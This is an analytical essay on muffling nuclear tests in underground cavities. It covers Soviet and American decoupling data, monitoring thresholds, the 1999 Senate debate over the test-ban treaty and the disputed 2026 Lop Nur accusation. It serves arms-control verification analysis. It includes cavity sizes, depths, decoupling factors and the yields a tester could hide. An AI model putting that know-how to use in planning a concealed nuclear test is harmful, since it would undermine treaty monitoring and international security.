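Deep salt slowly flows into any hole made in it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union set off fifteen nuclear explosions north of Astrakhan to create storage caverns for a gas field. In 2001 Leith told the seismologist Lynn Sykes that most, and perhaps all, of the caverns had closed within a few years. Sykes had served on the American team negotiating the 1974 treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Several very large salt cavities below about 900 m have also partly or completely collapsed. A collapse could ruin the test, and satellite radar might detect any sinking of the ground above.

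A shallower cavity stays open more easily but is more likely to leak. The underground ice rink that Norway built for the 1994 Winter Olympics is 61 m wide, large enough to resemble a test chamber, but it has only 25 to 50 m of rock above it. From 1970 the United States buried even its smallest Nevada tests at least 183 m deep.

In a salt cavity of the right size, a 1 kt explosion would press gas at about 150 atmospheres against some 8,000 square metres of wall. The methods developed for containing tamped explosions would be of little use, because a fully decoupled shot does not melt the wall and so leaves any existing cracks in place. An elongated cavity is easier to dig than a sphere, but its larger surface is likely to meet more cracks, and part of its wall is closer to the device.

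Muffling the seismic signal does not reduce the radioactivity. Air-sampling stations monitor for gases such as xenon, which are hard to trap because they are almost inert. Russian papers cited by the National Academy of Sciences report that every underground test at Novaya Zemlya and about half of those at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, released some radioactivity. A secret tester would presumably take more care than those teams, but would be using a method untried in hard rock. Salt has a better record, since the salt dome in Mississippi contained the products of both Salmon and Sterling. Leaks are therefore a stronger argument against secret tests in hard rock than against tests in salt.

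### Predicting the signal

Designers test a new device partly because they are unsure of its yield, and an explosion larger than planned would overload the cavity.

The 1976 Azgir test shows that predictions of muffling can be far off even when the yield is known. The explosion was 8 to 10 kt, in a cavity 74 m across that could have fully decoupled about 3 kt. According to the National Research Council, models adjusted to fit Sterling gave a decoupling factor of 50 to 65 for this shot, but distant stations measured only 12 to 15. The event had a magnitude of 4.06, and instruments as far away as Canada recorded it. News reports promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

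Given this result, the Fisk panel's own network would probably have detected the 50 kt test that the panel had in mind. By Latter's volume rule, adjusted for depth, 50 kt would overload the 400-foot sphere by a factor of about six, compared with about three at Azgir. Even if the test were muffled as well as the Azgir shot, its signal would resemble that of a tamped shot of 3 to 4 kt, with a magnitude of about 4.8.

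The only data on decoupling in hard rock come from chemical explosions, which gave factors of about 20 to 40. The Council thought that a government anxious to avoid exposure would plan for a factor of 10 to 20 and test no more than half a kiloton. Because decoupling is uncertain, a tester has to plan for the cavity working badly, while a monitor has to worry that it will work well.

### Secrecy and repeated tests

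Drillers, weapon designers, guards and the people who would use the results would all know part of the secret, and any of them might defect or be overheard. Past cases suggest that such secrets come out, though sometimes late or by luck. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about apparent South African preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari, which American intelligence had missed. South Africa then stopped the work under pressure.

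In 1979 the Soviet Union secretly exploded a device of about 0.3 kt in a Ukrainian coal mine, which the *New York Times* reported only in 1992. An analyst named Turnbull later cited the explosion as evidence that the Soviet Union had tested evasively in mines. The Council replied that a seismic array in Norway had picked it up at magnitude 3.3, and that soft rock explains the weak signal without any decoupling. The Council is right about the cause of the weak signal, but the seismologists published their analysis in 1993, after the newspaper had reported the date and time, and finding a known event in old records is much easier than noticing it when it happens.

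In a larger example from the National Academy of Sciences, Western seismologists missed 26 nuclear explosions at Semipalatinsk, most of them below 1 kt, until they gained access to records from stations in Central Asia after the Soviet Union broke up. The explosions were too small for the distant stations that the West relied on then. They violated no ban, and there is no suggestion that cavities hid them. Closer stations would have a much better chance of detecting such tests today.

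Weapon designers usually want several tests before they trust a new design, and each one could expose the programme. Reusing a cavity saves digging but means sending people and equipment back to a contaminated site. Some governments might still consider a single test worth the risk. The National Research Council gives the examples of a nuclear power checking the repair of a faulty warhead and a newcomer confirming its first implosion bomb.

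### Could a capable state manage it?

People who take the threat seriously can answer many of these objections. A test of a few hundred tons needs far less digging than one of several kilotons. A state might also use a suitable existing cavity. Sykes counted eight cavities from Soviet nuclear explosions in salt that could fully decouple at least 1 kt, the largest up to 4.2 kt. All eight are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, and the cavities in Russia could decouple at most 0.5 to 0.9 kt.

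Commercial storage caverns offer more choice, but they are normally full of oil, gas or brine. An abandoned salt mine is full of air but is likely to have old boreholes through which gas could escape. The United States gave up a plan to bury nuclear waste in a mine near Lyons, Kansas, partly because nobody could account for all the boreholes.

Partial decoupling would let a tester use a smaller cavity. Stevens and colleagues argued in 1991 that even a badly overloaded salt cavity could muffle an explosion very well. The Azgir test is strong evidence against this, at least for a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion has damaged. Elongated chambers are more promising, because small chemical explosions decoupled about as well in them as in spherical ones, though the risk of leaks remains.

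Turnbull and Leith both suggested that states could use large cavities to decouple explosions well over 1 kt. Turnbull's work is also the Council's source for the view that decoupling is impractical above 10 kt, so the two sides disagree less than it may seem. Others have claimed that 20 or even 50 kt is plausible. With Sterling's decoupling factor of 70, those explosions would produce seismic signals like those of tamped shots of about 290 and 710 tons. In 2002 the Academy put the detection threshold for most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa at 30 to 60 tons in hard rock, so monitors would detect such tests even if someone built the cavities.

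*Analysis of cavity-decoupled chemical explosions* (2002), from the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, describes decoupling as the most effective way to evade detection and therefore one of the most probable ways of violating the treaty. This ranking of methods is reasonable, but it does not show that a violation is likely.

A country that can meet one of these demands is also more likely to be able to meet the others, so multiplying the separate chances of meeting each one would underestimate its chance of meeting them all. A country with test experience, a big mining industry and tight control over remote regions could meet several at once. The Council named Russia and China as the states most capable of evasive testing. A country attempting its first nuclear test would find the same demands much harder to meet.

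### How large a test could stay hidden?

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment suggested a threshold of roughly 5 kt, allowing for decoupling. In 2002 the Academy started from a network that could detect tamped shots of 100 tons or less. Multiplying 100 tons by a decoupling factor of 70 gives an upper bound of 7 kt, which the Academy rejected as implausible because a tester would have to overcome every obstacle at once. It concluded that nobody could reliably hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kt, a figure based on its judgement of how hard the whole undertaking would be.

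Ten years later the National Research Council published limits for different kinds of monitoring. Its figures for distant stations apply to Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America. Regional stations are those within about 1,600 km of the explosion.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Tamped (kt) | Salt cavity, factor 70 (kt) | Hard-rock cavity, factor 20–40 (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional stations | 10% | 0.006 | 0.4 | 0.1–0.2 |
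| Regional stations | 90% | 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Distant stations | 10% | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Distant stations | 90% | 0.09 | 6.2 | 1.7–3.6 |

The 10 percent rows matter most because a secret tester would want good odds of escaping detection. The Council concluded from them that a tester in these regions would have to stay below 1 kt, even with full decoupling. This limit depends on the regional stations. If only distant stations were monitoring, a tester could go up to about 2.5 kt in salt. More broadly, the Council found that evasion is credible only below a few kilotons worldwide, and at most a few hundred tons in well-monitored places.

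Like the Fisk panel, the Council calculated its table by multiplying the limit for tamped shots by a decoupling factor, and warned against treating the results as practical limits. Its figures for distant stations and salt cavities are about 80 times lower than the panel's six-year figures. Better detection explains only a factor of about five, according to the panel's conversion from yield to magnitude. The remaining factor of about 15 comes from using a decoupling factor of 70 instead of 300 and from recognising that a tamped shot in stable hard rock produces a much stronger signal than Rainier did. The comparison is rough because the two groups defined their limits differently, but it suggests that the Nevada calibration inflated the 1961 figures more than poor instruments did.

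People who agree on these limits can still disagree about how much they matter. The Fisk panel thought that secret tests of up to 1 kt might allow the Soviet Union to make all the improvements it could foresee in tactical weapons of up to 20 to 50 kt. The Council accepted that Russia could use small hidden tests to modernise its arsenal or develop new low-yield weapons, but found no benefit from such tests that would force the United States to resume testing.

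## How has decoupling been argued in later treaty and ratification debates?

In October 1999 Trent Lott, the Republican leader of the US Senate, told his colleagues that a 70 kt test in a large cavity could look like a 1 kt test. The largest nuclear explosion in an air-filled cavity until then was the Soviet shot of 8 to 10 kt at Azgir, which distant stations had recorded.

In *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*, Sykes (2000) recounts that Teller and Latter once argued that a 300 kt explosion could look like a 1 kt one. In 1960 they told Congress that placing heat-absorbing material such as carbon in the cavity could raise the decoupling factor to 2,000. Very small nuclear explosions in Nevada later showed no such gain. Lott made the same calculation as Teller and Latter, multiplying the decoupling factor by 1 kt, but used a factor of 70 instead of 300.

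### From the partial ban to zero yield

Decoupling had little bearing on whether the Senate should ratify the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, because the treaty left underground tests legal and nobody needed to muffle them. Time magazine reported that the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1. The committee's chairman, William Fulbright, told the Senate that every witness except Teller thought the advantages outweighed the risks. His speech, in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), also lists what the Kennedy administration had promised in return: intensive underground testing, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere and better detection of foreign tests.

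Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. That weakened the case against a comprehensive ban for tamped explosions, but it did not answer the argument about cavities. They add that seismologists can measure what a network detects, but that whether this is good enough is a political question.

The U.S. Senate held hearings on the prospects for a comprehensive test ban in 1971, 1972 and 1973. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated from 1977 to 1980 but did not conclude a treaty. The record of a 1977 Senate hearing on the threshold treaties includes material on weapons reliability under a comprehensive ban, the issue that would dominate the 1999 debate.

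In the 1980s the dispute was over how low a monitoring threshold seismologists could promise, which depended mostly on decoupling. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment put the threshold below 1 kt without evasion and around 5 kt with it. To show what evasion would take, it drew the cavity needed to decouple 5 kt in salt at a depth of 820 m. The cavity had a radius of at least 43 m and could hold the Statue of Liberty and its pedestal.

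Leith, then at the US Geological Survey, circulated a reply in 1993. His chart, the "Liberty Scale", gave the sizes of existing underground spaces as multiples of that cavity. Lawrence Turnbull, who advised the intelligence agencies on arms control, used it in talks on evasion. The chart seemed to show that large chambers in hard rock could fully decouple explosions of up to 15 kt. Sykes got about 1.5 kt from Leith's data, after leaving out chambers too shallow to contain an explosion and allowing for the larger volume that a shallow cavity needs. Sykes's argument is stronger, since one of the largest spaces on the chart, the Sarawak cave, is open to the atmosphere.

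The Senate still approved the threshold treaties in 1990, since decoupling hardly matters under a cap of 150 kt. President Clinton at first considered a comprehensive ban of limited duration that would permit very small explosions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008), but in 1995 he chose a permanent ban with zero yield. According to Lott, the Defense Department had until then wanted to allow tests of up to 500 tons. The zero-yield limit left the treaty open to the old objection that no monitoring network can rule out very small tests.

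### The Senate debate of October 1999

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, and the Republican leadership did not bring it to a vote for two years. Forty-five Democrats signed a letter demanding action. Lott offered them a quick vote at the end of September 1999, and they accepted two days later.

The treaty's opponents had prepared much better than its supporters. Sykes reports that the staffs of two Republican senators, Paul Coverdell and Jon Kyl, had spent months secretly compiling briefing books against it. An aide to Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had worked on nothing else for two years. News then emerged that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance (Kudrik 1999).

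Decoupling entered the debate through letters, testimony and speeches, many of them in the Congressional Record (1999).

| Who | Decoupling factor | Yield that a tester could hide | Conditions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six former defence secretaries, 6 October | Up to 70 | "Significantly larger" than 1 kt | A large cavity, size not given |
| Two American scientific societies, 6 October | Not given | At most a few kilotons | Long testing experience and extraordinary technical skill |
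| Lott, 8 October | Up to 70 | 70 kt | A large cavity, size not given |
| Helms | Not quoted | 60 kt | None quoted; he called every country of concern capable of it |
| James Woolsey, former CIA director, quoted by Lott | Not given | Not given | "Caverns or caves" |

The former secretaries, among them Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, were more careful than Lott, but they wrongly stated that the United States had demonstrated decoupling in two tests in Mississippi in 1966. Only one of the two tests, Sterling, was decoupled; the other, Salmon, was a tamped shot fired in 1964.

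Lott relied on Turnbull for the claim that a state could build the cavity. Turnbull had said that the mining and petroleum literature showed large cavities to be feasible in salt and hard rock, at a small cost compared with producing the nuclear material for a bomb. He had also said it was feasible to contain the radioactive debris. Turnbull's statements, as Lott quoted them, didn't specify a yield, and they are much easier to defend for half a kiloton than for 70 kilotons.

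According to Sykes, nobody challenged the figures of 60 and 70 kt during the debate. Two days before Lott spoke, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America had issued a joint statement that would have served as an answer. The societies accepted that cavities muffle explosions but thought that detection was likely and that no nation could rely on hiding a test programme.

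In *Honorable Richard G. Lugar*, Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican who opposed the treaty, complained that the Senate was considering it in an "abrupt and truncated manner". Lott replied to such complaints that he expected 16 to 18 hours of floor debate, about as many as for the Chemical Weapons Convention and more than the six for the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The comparison is fair, but the senators lacked time with experts. Only one witness, the deputy director of the CIA, testified specifically about verification, in a closed session. Congress had also abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which could have checked Lott's figure quickly.

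Several senators went further and claimed that Russia was already testing in a large granite cave on Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Sykes answered that the test site has no granite, and that large, deep caves are usually full of water, which would spoil the muffling. Press reports dated one suspected test to 23 September 1999. Norwegian seismologists could have detected an event of magnitude 1.84 there that day, but they recorded nothing. Sykes estimated that any explosion must have been smaller than about 1 ton if tamped, and was unlikely to have exceeded 15 tons if fully decoupled.

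### From a factor of 70 to a 70 kt test

Lott's arithmetic is correct, since reducing the signal of a 70 kt explosion by a factor of 70 leaves a signal the size of a 1 kt shot's. But concluding that a 70 kt test could be hidden also requires assuming that a suitable cavity exists, that it would muffle the explosion as well as Sterling's did, and that monitors would miss a signal that small.

The cavity has to grow with the yield. Compared with the Office of Technology Assessment's cavity for 5 kt, one for 70 kt needs 14 times the volume:

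$$43\ \text{m} \times 14^{1/3} \approx 104\ \text{m}$$

Lott's claim requires a spherical cavity more than 200 m across, with a volume of about 4.7 million cubic metres. That is about 240 times the volume of Sterling's cavity, which measured 19,600 cubic metres. By the industry's rule of thumb, washing it out of salt would take some 33 million cubic metres of water.

The tester would also have a limited choice of depths for the cavity. Sykes gives about 1,000 m as the greatest depth at which an air-filled cavity in salt stays open. The cavity must also be deep enough to contain the explosion. Before the treaty, the United States buried tests larger than 3 kt at a depth of at least 122 m times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, which is about 500 m for 70 kt. The overlying rock exerts less pressure at that depth, so the cavity's radius would have to increase to about 122 m.

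By Sykes's ratio of about 20 to 1, making the cavity with a nuclear explosion would take a tamped shot of 1.4 megatons, more than nine times the limit in the 1974 treaty.

Hard rock is no easier. In 1992 J. E. Carothers, who had headed the panel that reviewed the containment of American tests, said that a cavity to decouple even 20 kt in hard rock would be an unprecedented feat of engineering, and that he would not enter it himself. He said his old panel would probably not approve the test.

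In 1961, the Fisk panel thought engineers could possibly dig a salt cavity of about the size Lott's claim required. But nobody had built one in the 38 years since, and Lott did not mention this requirement.

The factor of 70 is also less reliable than Lott implied. He quoted it correctly as "up to a factor of 70", but then treated the maximum as something a tester could count on. That maximum applies only to low-frequency waves, and by 1999 seismologists had access to stations in Russia, Central Asia, China and Mongolia that were close enough to use higher frequencies. Sykes therefore thought a factor of 20 was more realistic for Russian salt, which would make a 70 kt test look like 3.5 kt. With the factor of 12 to 15 measured at Azgir, it would look like 5 or 6 kt.

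A signal equivalent to 1 kt would generally not have escaped detection either. The treaty's seismic network is designed to detect events of magnitude 4.0 anywhere in the world. In regions that transmit seismic waves well, including much of Russia, India and North Korea, that magnitude corresponds to a tamped explosion of 0.2 to 0.5 kt in hard rock. Elsewhere it can correspond to 0.8 kt to a few kilotons, so Lott's statement could have been true of some places if the network had only met its design goal. But the network already performed much better than that north of about 25 degrees north latitude, an area that includes Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Iraq.

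Good evidence supported a more modest claim. Stations outside the Soviet Union had detected explosions in the flooded cavity at Azgir with magnitudes as low as 2.8 and 3.0. Sykes calculated that fully decoupled shots of 2 and 3 kt would produce signals of the same size if the decoupling factor was 70, as would shots of 0.4 and 0.7 kt if it was 20. Russia might therefore have hidden a test of about 2 kt in salt if everything went well, which is about a thirty-fifth of the yield Lott gave the Senate.

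### How much decoupling counted in 1999

The treaty's opponents worried more about the condition of America's own weapons. Without explosive tests, the United States would have to rely on the Stockpile Stewardship Program, a plan to keep ageing warheads reliable through laboratory experiments and computer simulation. The programme would not be complete until 2010, and nobody could guarantee it would work.

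The Record for 8 October contains five letters urging the Senate to reject the treaty or put off the vote. All five raised the reliability of the stockpile. Only the former defence secretaries mentioned decoupling, near the end of a long letter whose "dominant, inescapable" concern was declining confidence in American weapons. A group of conservative organisations complained in one sentence that other states could cheat undetected. The other three letters did not mention detection. They came from Bob Dole, the former Republican leader; John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, who wanted a delay.

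Lott's speech had a similar balance. He spent most of it on the stockpile and then listed four defects in the treaty. Verification was the third, and he gave decoupling a few paragraphs within it. The Senate's Republican Policy Committee made its case on 5 October without mentioning cheating, at least in the passage that the government's International Information Programs reprinted.

Party politics probably decided the timing of the vote and may have decided its result. Arlen Specter, one of the few Republicans who supported the treaty, said that all 45 Democrats reportedly supported it but very few Republicans did. He said a postponement had failed because Lott would not delay the vote if he then had to face demands for it throughout the election year of 2000, and Clinton would not promise to stop asking. Specter also recalled that John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services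 Committee, had told him the evidence was adequate for a vote for or against the treaty, depending on how one looked at it.

On 13 October the last attempt at a compromise failed. International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) reported that Warner and some other opponents had tried to avoid a vote because of the message a rejection would send abroad. The Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48, leaving supporters 19 votes short of the 67 they needed.

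Lott's 70 kt claim cannot have done much to bring about the treaty's defeat, because Specter had told the Senate earlier that day, 8 October, that the treaty did not have the votes. Some doubt remains, since the briefing books may have given senators the same argument weeks before. But even if physicists had proved in September 1999 that cavities do not muffle explosions at all, the stockpile argument would have been just as strong, and opponents could still have pointed out that no network detects every tamped test of a few tons. Woolsey thought a zero-yield limit unverifiable partly because it was so low, and decoupling was only an additional reason. Sykes regards verification and reliability as stand-ins for a larger disagreement over what keeps the country safe and prevents nuclear war.

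### What a ban costs the states that keep it

The opponents had a much better argument than the one about 70 kt. C. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, told the Senate that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero while others tested up to the limit of detection. This argument depends on only two premises, that some tests escape detection and that such tests are useful. Decoupling supports the first because it raises the yield that can escape detection, even if only to 1 kt. The former secretaries asserted the second, writing that tests below 1 kt can be militarily useful.

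Lott also responded to the objection that somebody would notice the digging. He quoted David Kay, who had led United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Kay's team found a nuclear programme that had cost $10 billion and employed 15,000 people at 25 sites, and by his account American intelligence had missed it. The example is a fair warning against assuming that spies or satellites will catch a hidden project, but it is weaker as a parallel to a secret test because Iraq never set off a nuclear explosion for seismologists to detect.

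Supporters of the treaty mostly disputed that small tests were useful. The physicist Richard Garwin testified that tests well below about 10 kt would do little to help a state develop a hydrogen bomb. His testimony is consistent with American practice from 1980 to 1984, when the most common test yields were between 7 and 20 kt and only about 5 percent of tests were below 1 kt. The official American goal was to identify evasive tests of "about a few kilotons" with high confidence over broad areas of the globe. Sykes thought that the treaty network and other American sources together could meet this goal.

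They could also ask what the Senate would gain by rejecting the treaty. Without it in force, a state could legally test underground and would not need a cavity to hide the explosion. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, and International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999) reported that Republicans who had just voted against the treaty wanted the moratorium to continue. The United States, as the honest party, was thus already under the disadvantage that Robinson feared, without any binding promise from other states. Clinton (1999), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, made this point to the treaty's opponents a week before the vote.

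Opponents could answer that a president can end a moratorium whenever a warhead develops a fault, whereas the treaty is permanent. The treaty lets a party withdraw to protect its supreme national interests, but Lott doubted that any president would use the clause. This is a serious reason to prefer a moratorium, though it concerns the reliability of American warheads and would be just as strong if every foreign test were detectable.

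### After the rejection

After the vote, Clinton said in a statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute that the treaty was still on the Senate calendar and "will not go away". Sykes published his rebuttal of the 60 and 70 kt claims in the spring of 2000, more than half a year after the vote. He proposed sending the staffs of key senators small teams, each with one expert on verification, one on the stockpile and one on the treaty's overall benefits. The next president, George W. Bush, kept the moratorium but did not pursue the treaty.

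Ratification was under discussion again by June 2009. That month, Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, examined "safeguards", measures the United States could adopt on its own to reduce the treaty's risks. The Kennedy administration had won votes with similar promises in 1963. Clinton had attached six safeguards to his treaty, but Lott argued that they proved it could not stand on its own merits. Of the issues the Senate debated in 1999, Medalia put first whether the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons.

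In 2012, thirteen years after Lott's speech, the National Research Council still found the 70 kt claim common enough to need a rebuttal. The Senate has not voted on the treaty since the 1999 debate.

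## Can a faint signal be evidence of a muffled test?

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a decoupled nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang. The main physical evidence Washington has offered in public is a very weak seismic signal recorded in Kazakhstan. According to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), Washington had never before directly accused China of violating the CTBT, which both countries have signed but not ratified.

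### The accusation and the replies

Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation on 6 February at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He also claimed that China had been preparing for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He gave no seismic data. He brought up the Chinese tests while explaining why President Trump had ordered the Pentagon in October 2025 to start testing American weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

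Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, replied the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), he reported that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on that date, though he put its detection threshold at about 500 tons. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, found no sign of an explosion in the public seismic data either. NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* mentioned decoupling as a possible reason for the lack of evidence.

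China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's statement in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that a station in Kazakhstan about 720 km from Lop Nur had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, identifies the station as Makanchi. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but "a singular explosion". Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reported that he ruled out mining blasts and an earthquake.

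That day Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and he said that nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) says it is unclear why Floyd had not mentioned them earlier. Floyd's two statements are compatible, because the earlier one ruled out only events that looked like a nuclear test. Still, many readers probably took the earlier statement to mean that the network had recorded nothing.

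NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, found the same signal. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion, but NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can produce a similar pattern, particularly when only one good station records them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence".

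Yeaw was more cautious on 23 February. He now called the event "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

The dispute was still unresolved in the autumn. In *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published in August, the German research institute SWP took the accusation seriously but judged the evidence inconclusive. On 25 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments had been quietly holding talks about China's growing arsenal, amid American doubts that China was keeping to the test ban (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026).

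### What yield would fit magnitude 2.75?

The magnitude alone does not determine the yield, because the decoupling factor is unknown. The Balapan relation that Richards and Zavales quote is a reasonable starting point, since it comes from a site in the same part of the world. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor $D$, then

$$2.75 = 4.45 + 0.75\,\log_{10} Y - \log_{10} D$$

where $Y$ is the yield in kilotons. The last column of the table uses a simpler rule. It starts from Yeaw's estimate of 10 tons for a tamped shot in hard rock and multiplies by the decoupling factor.

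| Decoupling factor | Yield by the Balapan relation | Yield by simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tamped) | about 5 tons | 10 tons |
| 10 | about 120 tons | 100 tons |
| 20 | about 290 tons | 200 tons |
| 40 | about 740 tons | 400 tons |
| 70 | about 1.6 kt | 700 tons |

The same signal could therefore come from a 5-ton explosion or one 300 times larger. DiNanno's "hundreds of tons" falls within this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any yield he could have named.

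None of these figures is precise. The Balapan relation was fitted to much larger explosions, and nobody knows whether its slope holds at a few tons. If the relation is right at 1 kt but the signal is proportional to yield below that, a tamped shot of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of 20 tons instead of 5. Osugi reports NORSAR's own estimate as 3 to 15 tons. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude, which would not be surprising for a weak signal at one station, would change the estimated yield by a factor of about 2.5.

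The bottom row is the least likely to apply to Lop Nur because it uses Sterling's factor, which was measured in salt. The National Research Council found no salt thick enough for decoupled testing at the Chinese site, and Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite or other types of rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site geologically suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but a salt lake need not have thick salt beneath it. For hard rock, the only measured factors come from chemical explosions, and they suggest that the middle rows apply. A fully decoupled test of 290 tons would need a chamber roughly 27 to 33 m across at Sterling's depth.

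The signal probably cannot show whether there was a cavity. By the scaling used earlier for salt, the corner frequency is about 41 Hz for a tamped 5-ton shot and about 25 Hz for a 1.6 kt shot in a full-size cavity. Below about 25 Hz, both spectra are flat and look alike. Waves of 25 Hz or more from such a weak event are unlikely to rise above the noise 720 km away. So even if Yeaw is right that the event was an explosion, his claim that China muffled it needs other evidence.

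SWP overlooks this problem in one of its arguments. It assumes that China decoupled the explosion, multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get a yield of 200 to 400 tons, and argues that such a large yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion. The yield is that large only because SWP assumed decoupling, so it cannot support the conclusion that the explosion was nuclear. Without a cavity, the signal fits about 5 tons of conventional explosive by Yeaw's own estimate.

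### When does a weak signal count as evidence?

A signal supports the accusation only to the extent that a muffled test would be more likely to produce it than an earthquake or an ordinary blast would. Bayes' rule expresses this as a likelihood ratio $L$:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times L, \qquad L = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{muffled test})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{no test})}$$

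If $L$ is 1, the signal should change nobody's mind, however suspicious it looks.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before examining the waves, an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the event was a muffled test, a 60 percent chance that it was an earthquake and a 35 percent chance that it was a mining or construction blast. The analyst then learns that the compressional waves are relatively strong and that the signal looks like a single shot instead of the rapid series of charges that miners usually fire.

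| Explanation | Chance at the start | Chance that it gives strong compressional waves | Chance after the first finding | Chance that it looks like a single shot | Chance after both findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffled test | 5% | 80% | 9% | 90% | 18% |
| Earthquake | 60% | 20% | 27% | 90% | 54% |
| Mining or construction blast | 35% | 80% | 64% | 20% | 28% |

The first finding makes an earthquake less likely, but it supports an ordinary blast as much as a nuclear test. The second makes an ordinary blast less likely and an earthquake more likely again. Together they have a likelihood ratio of a little over 4 in favour of a nuclear test. An analyst who had put the chance of a test at 50 percent, perhaps because of secret intelligence, would raise it to 81 percent, while one who started at half a percent would raise it to 2 percent.

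Yeaw in effect puts much smaller numbers in the rows for earthquakes and blasts. If only 1 percent of earthquakes gave such strong compressional waves, and only 2 percent of ordinary blasts looked like a single shot, the first analyst would end at 77 percent. Yeaw and NORSAR therefore disagree partly about how often small earthquakes near Lop Nur look like explosions when recorded at Makanchi, which can be measured.

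Historical tests offer only limited help in interpreting a faint signal. The ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, so even the smallest made a signal about 140 times larger than the one in 2020, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Analysts can identify events of that size much more easily. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared records of a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site from stations across central Asia and found that they looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past tests. With few stations and weak signals, different combinations of source type, depth and yield can fit the same data, according to *Full Moment Tensor and Source Characteristic of Remote Nuclear Explosions*.

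The table also leaves out the possibility of a single chemical explosion at the test site. The treaty permits such explosions, and the United States set one off in Nevada in September 2026 to study decoupling, as The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reported. Such a shot could produce strong compressional waves and would look like a single explosion, so neither of Yeaw's arguments rules it out.

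### The second event

Floyd's two events are hard to reconcile with Yeaw's "singular explosion". SWP suggests that the first event was the test and the second, 12 seconds later, was the collapse of the cavity. Stone (2026) confirms in *Can it Be An Earthquake* that an explosion followed by a collapse can produce two closely spaced jolts, but so can earthquakes.

A collapse would also be odd after a well-muffled test. Full decoupling requires the rock to stay within its elastic limit, so a cavity that collapsed seconds after the shot had probably been overloaded or badly built. Its decoupling factor would then be lower than planned, and the yield inferred from the signal would be smaller than if full decoupling were assumed. A collapse pulls the surrounding rock inward, so seismologists could look for a downward first motion in the second signal, but noise may hide it.

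The estimated locations are too uncertain to settle the matter. Floyd's coordinates put the two events about 60 km apart, too far for one to be an explosion and the other the collapse of its cavity. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) notes that both are more than 100 km from the test site. If the coordinates were exact, they would count heavily against the accusation. But with one station, seismologists must estimate the direction the waves came from, and at a distance of 720 km, an error of 5 degrees moves the source by about 60 km. The two events may therefore have happened in the same place, possibly Lop Nur.

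### How surprising is a small event near Lop Nur?

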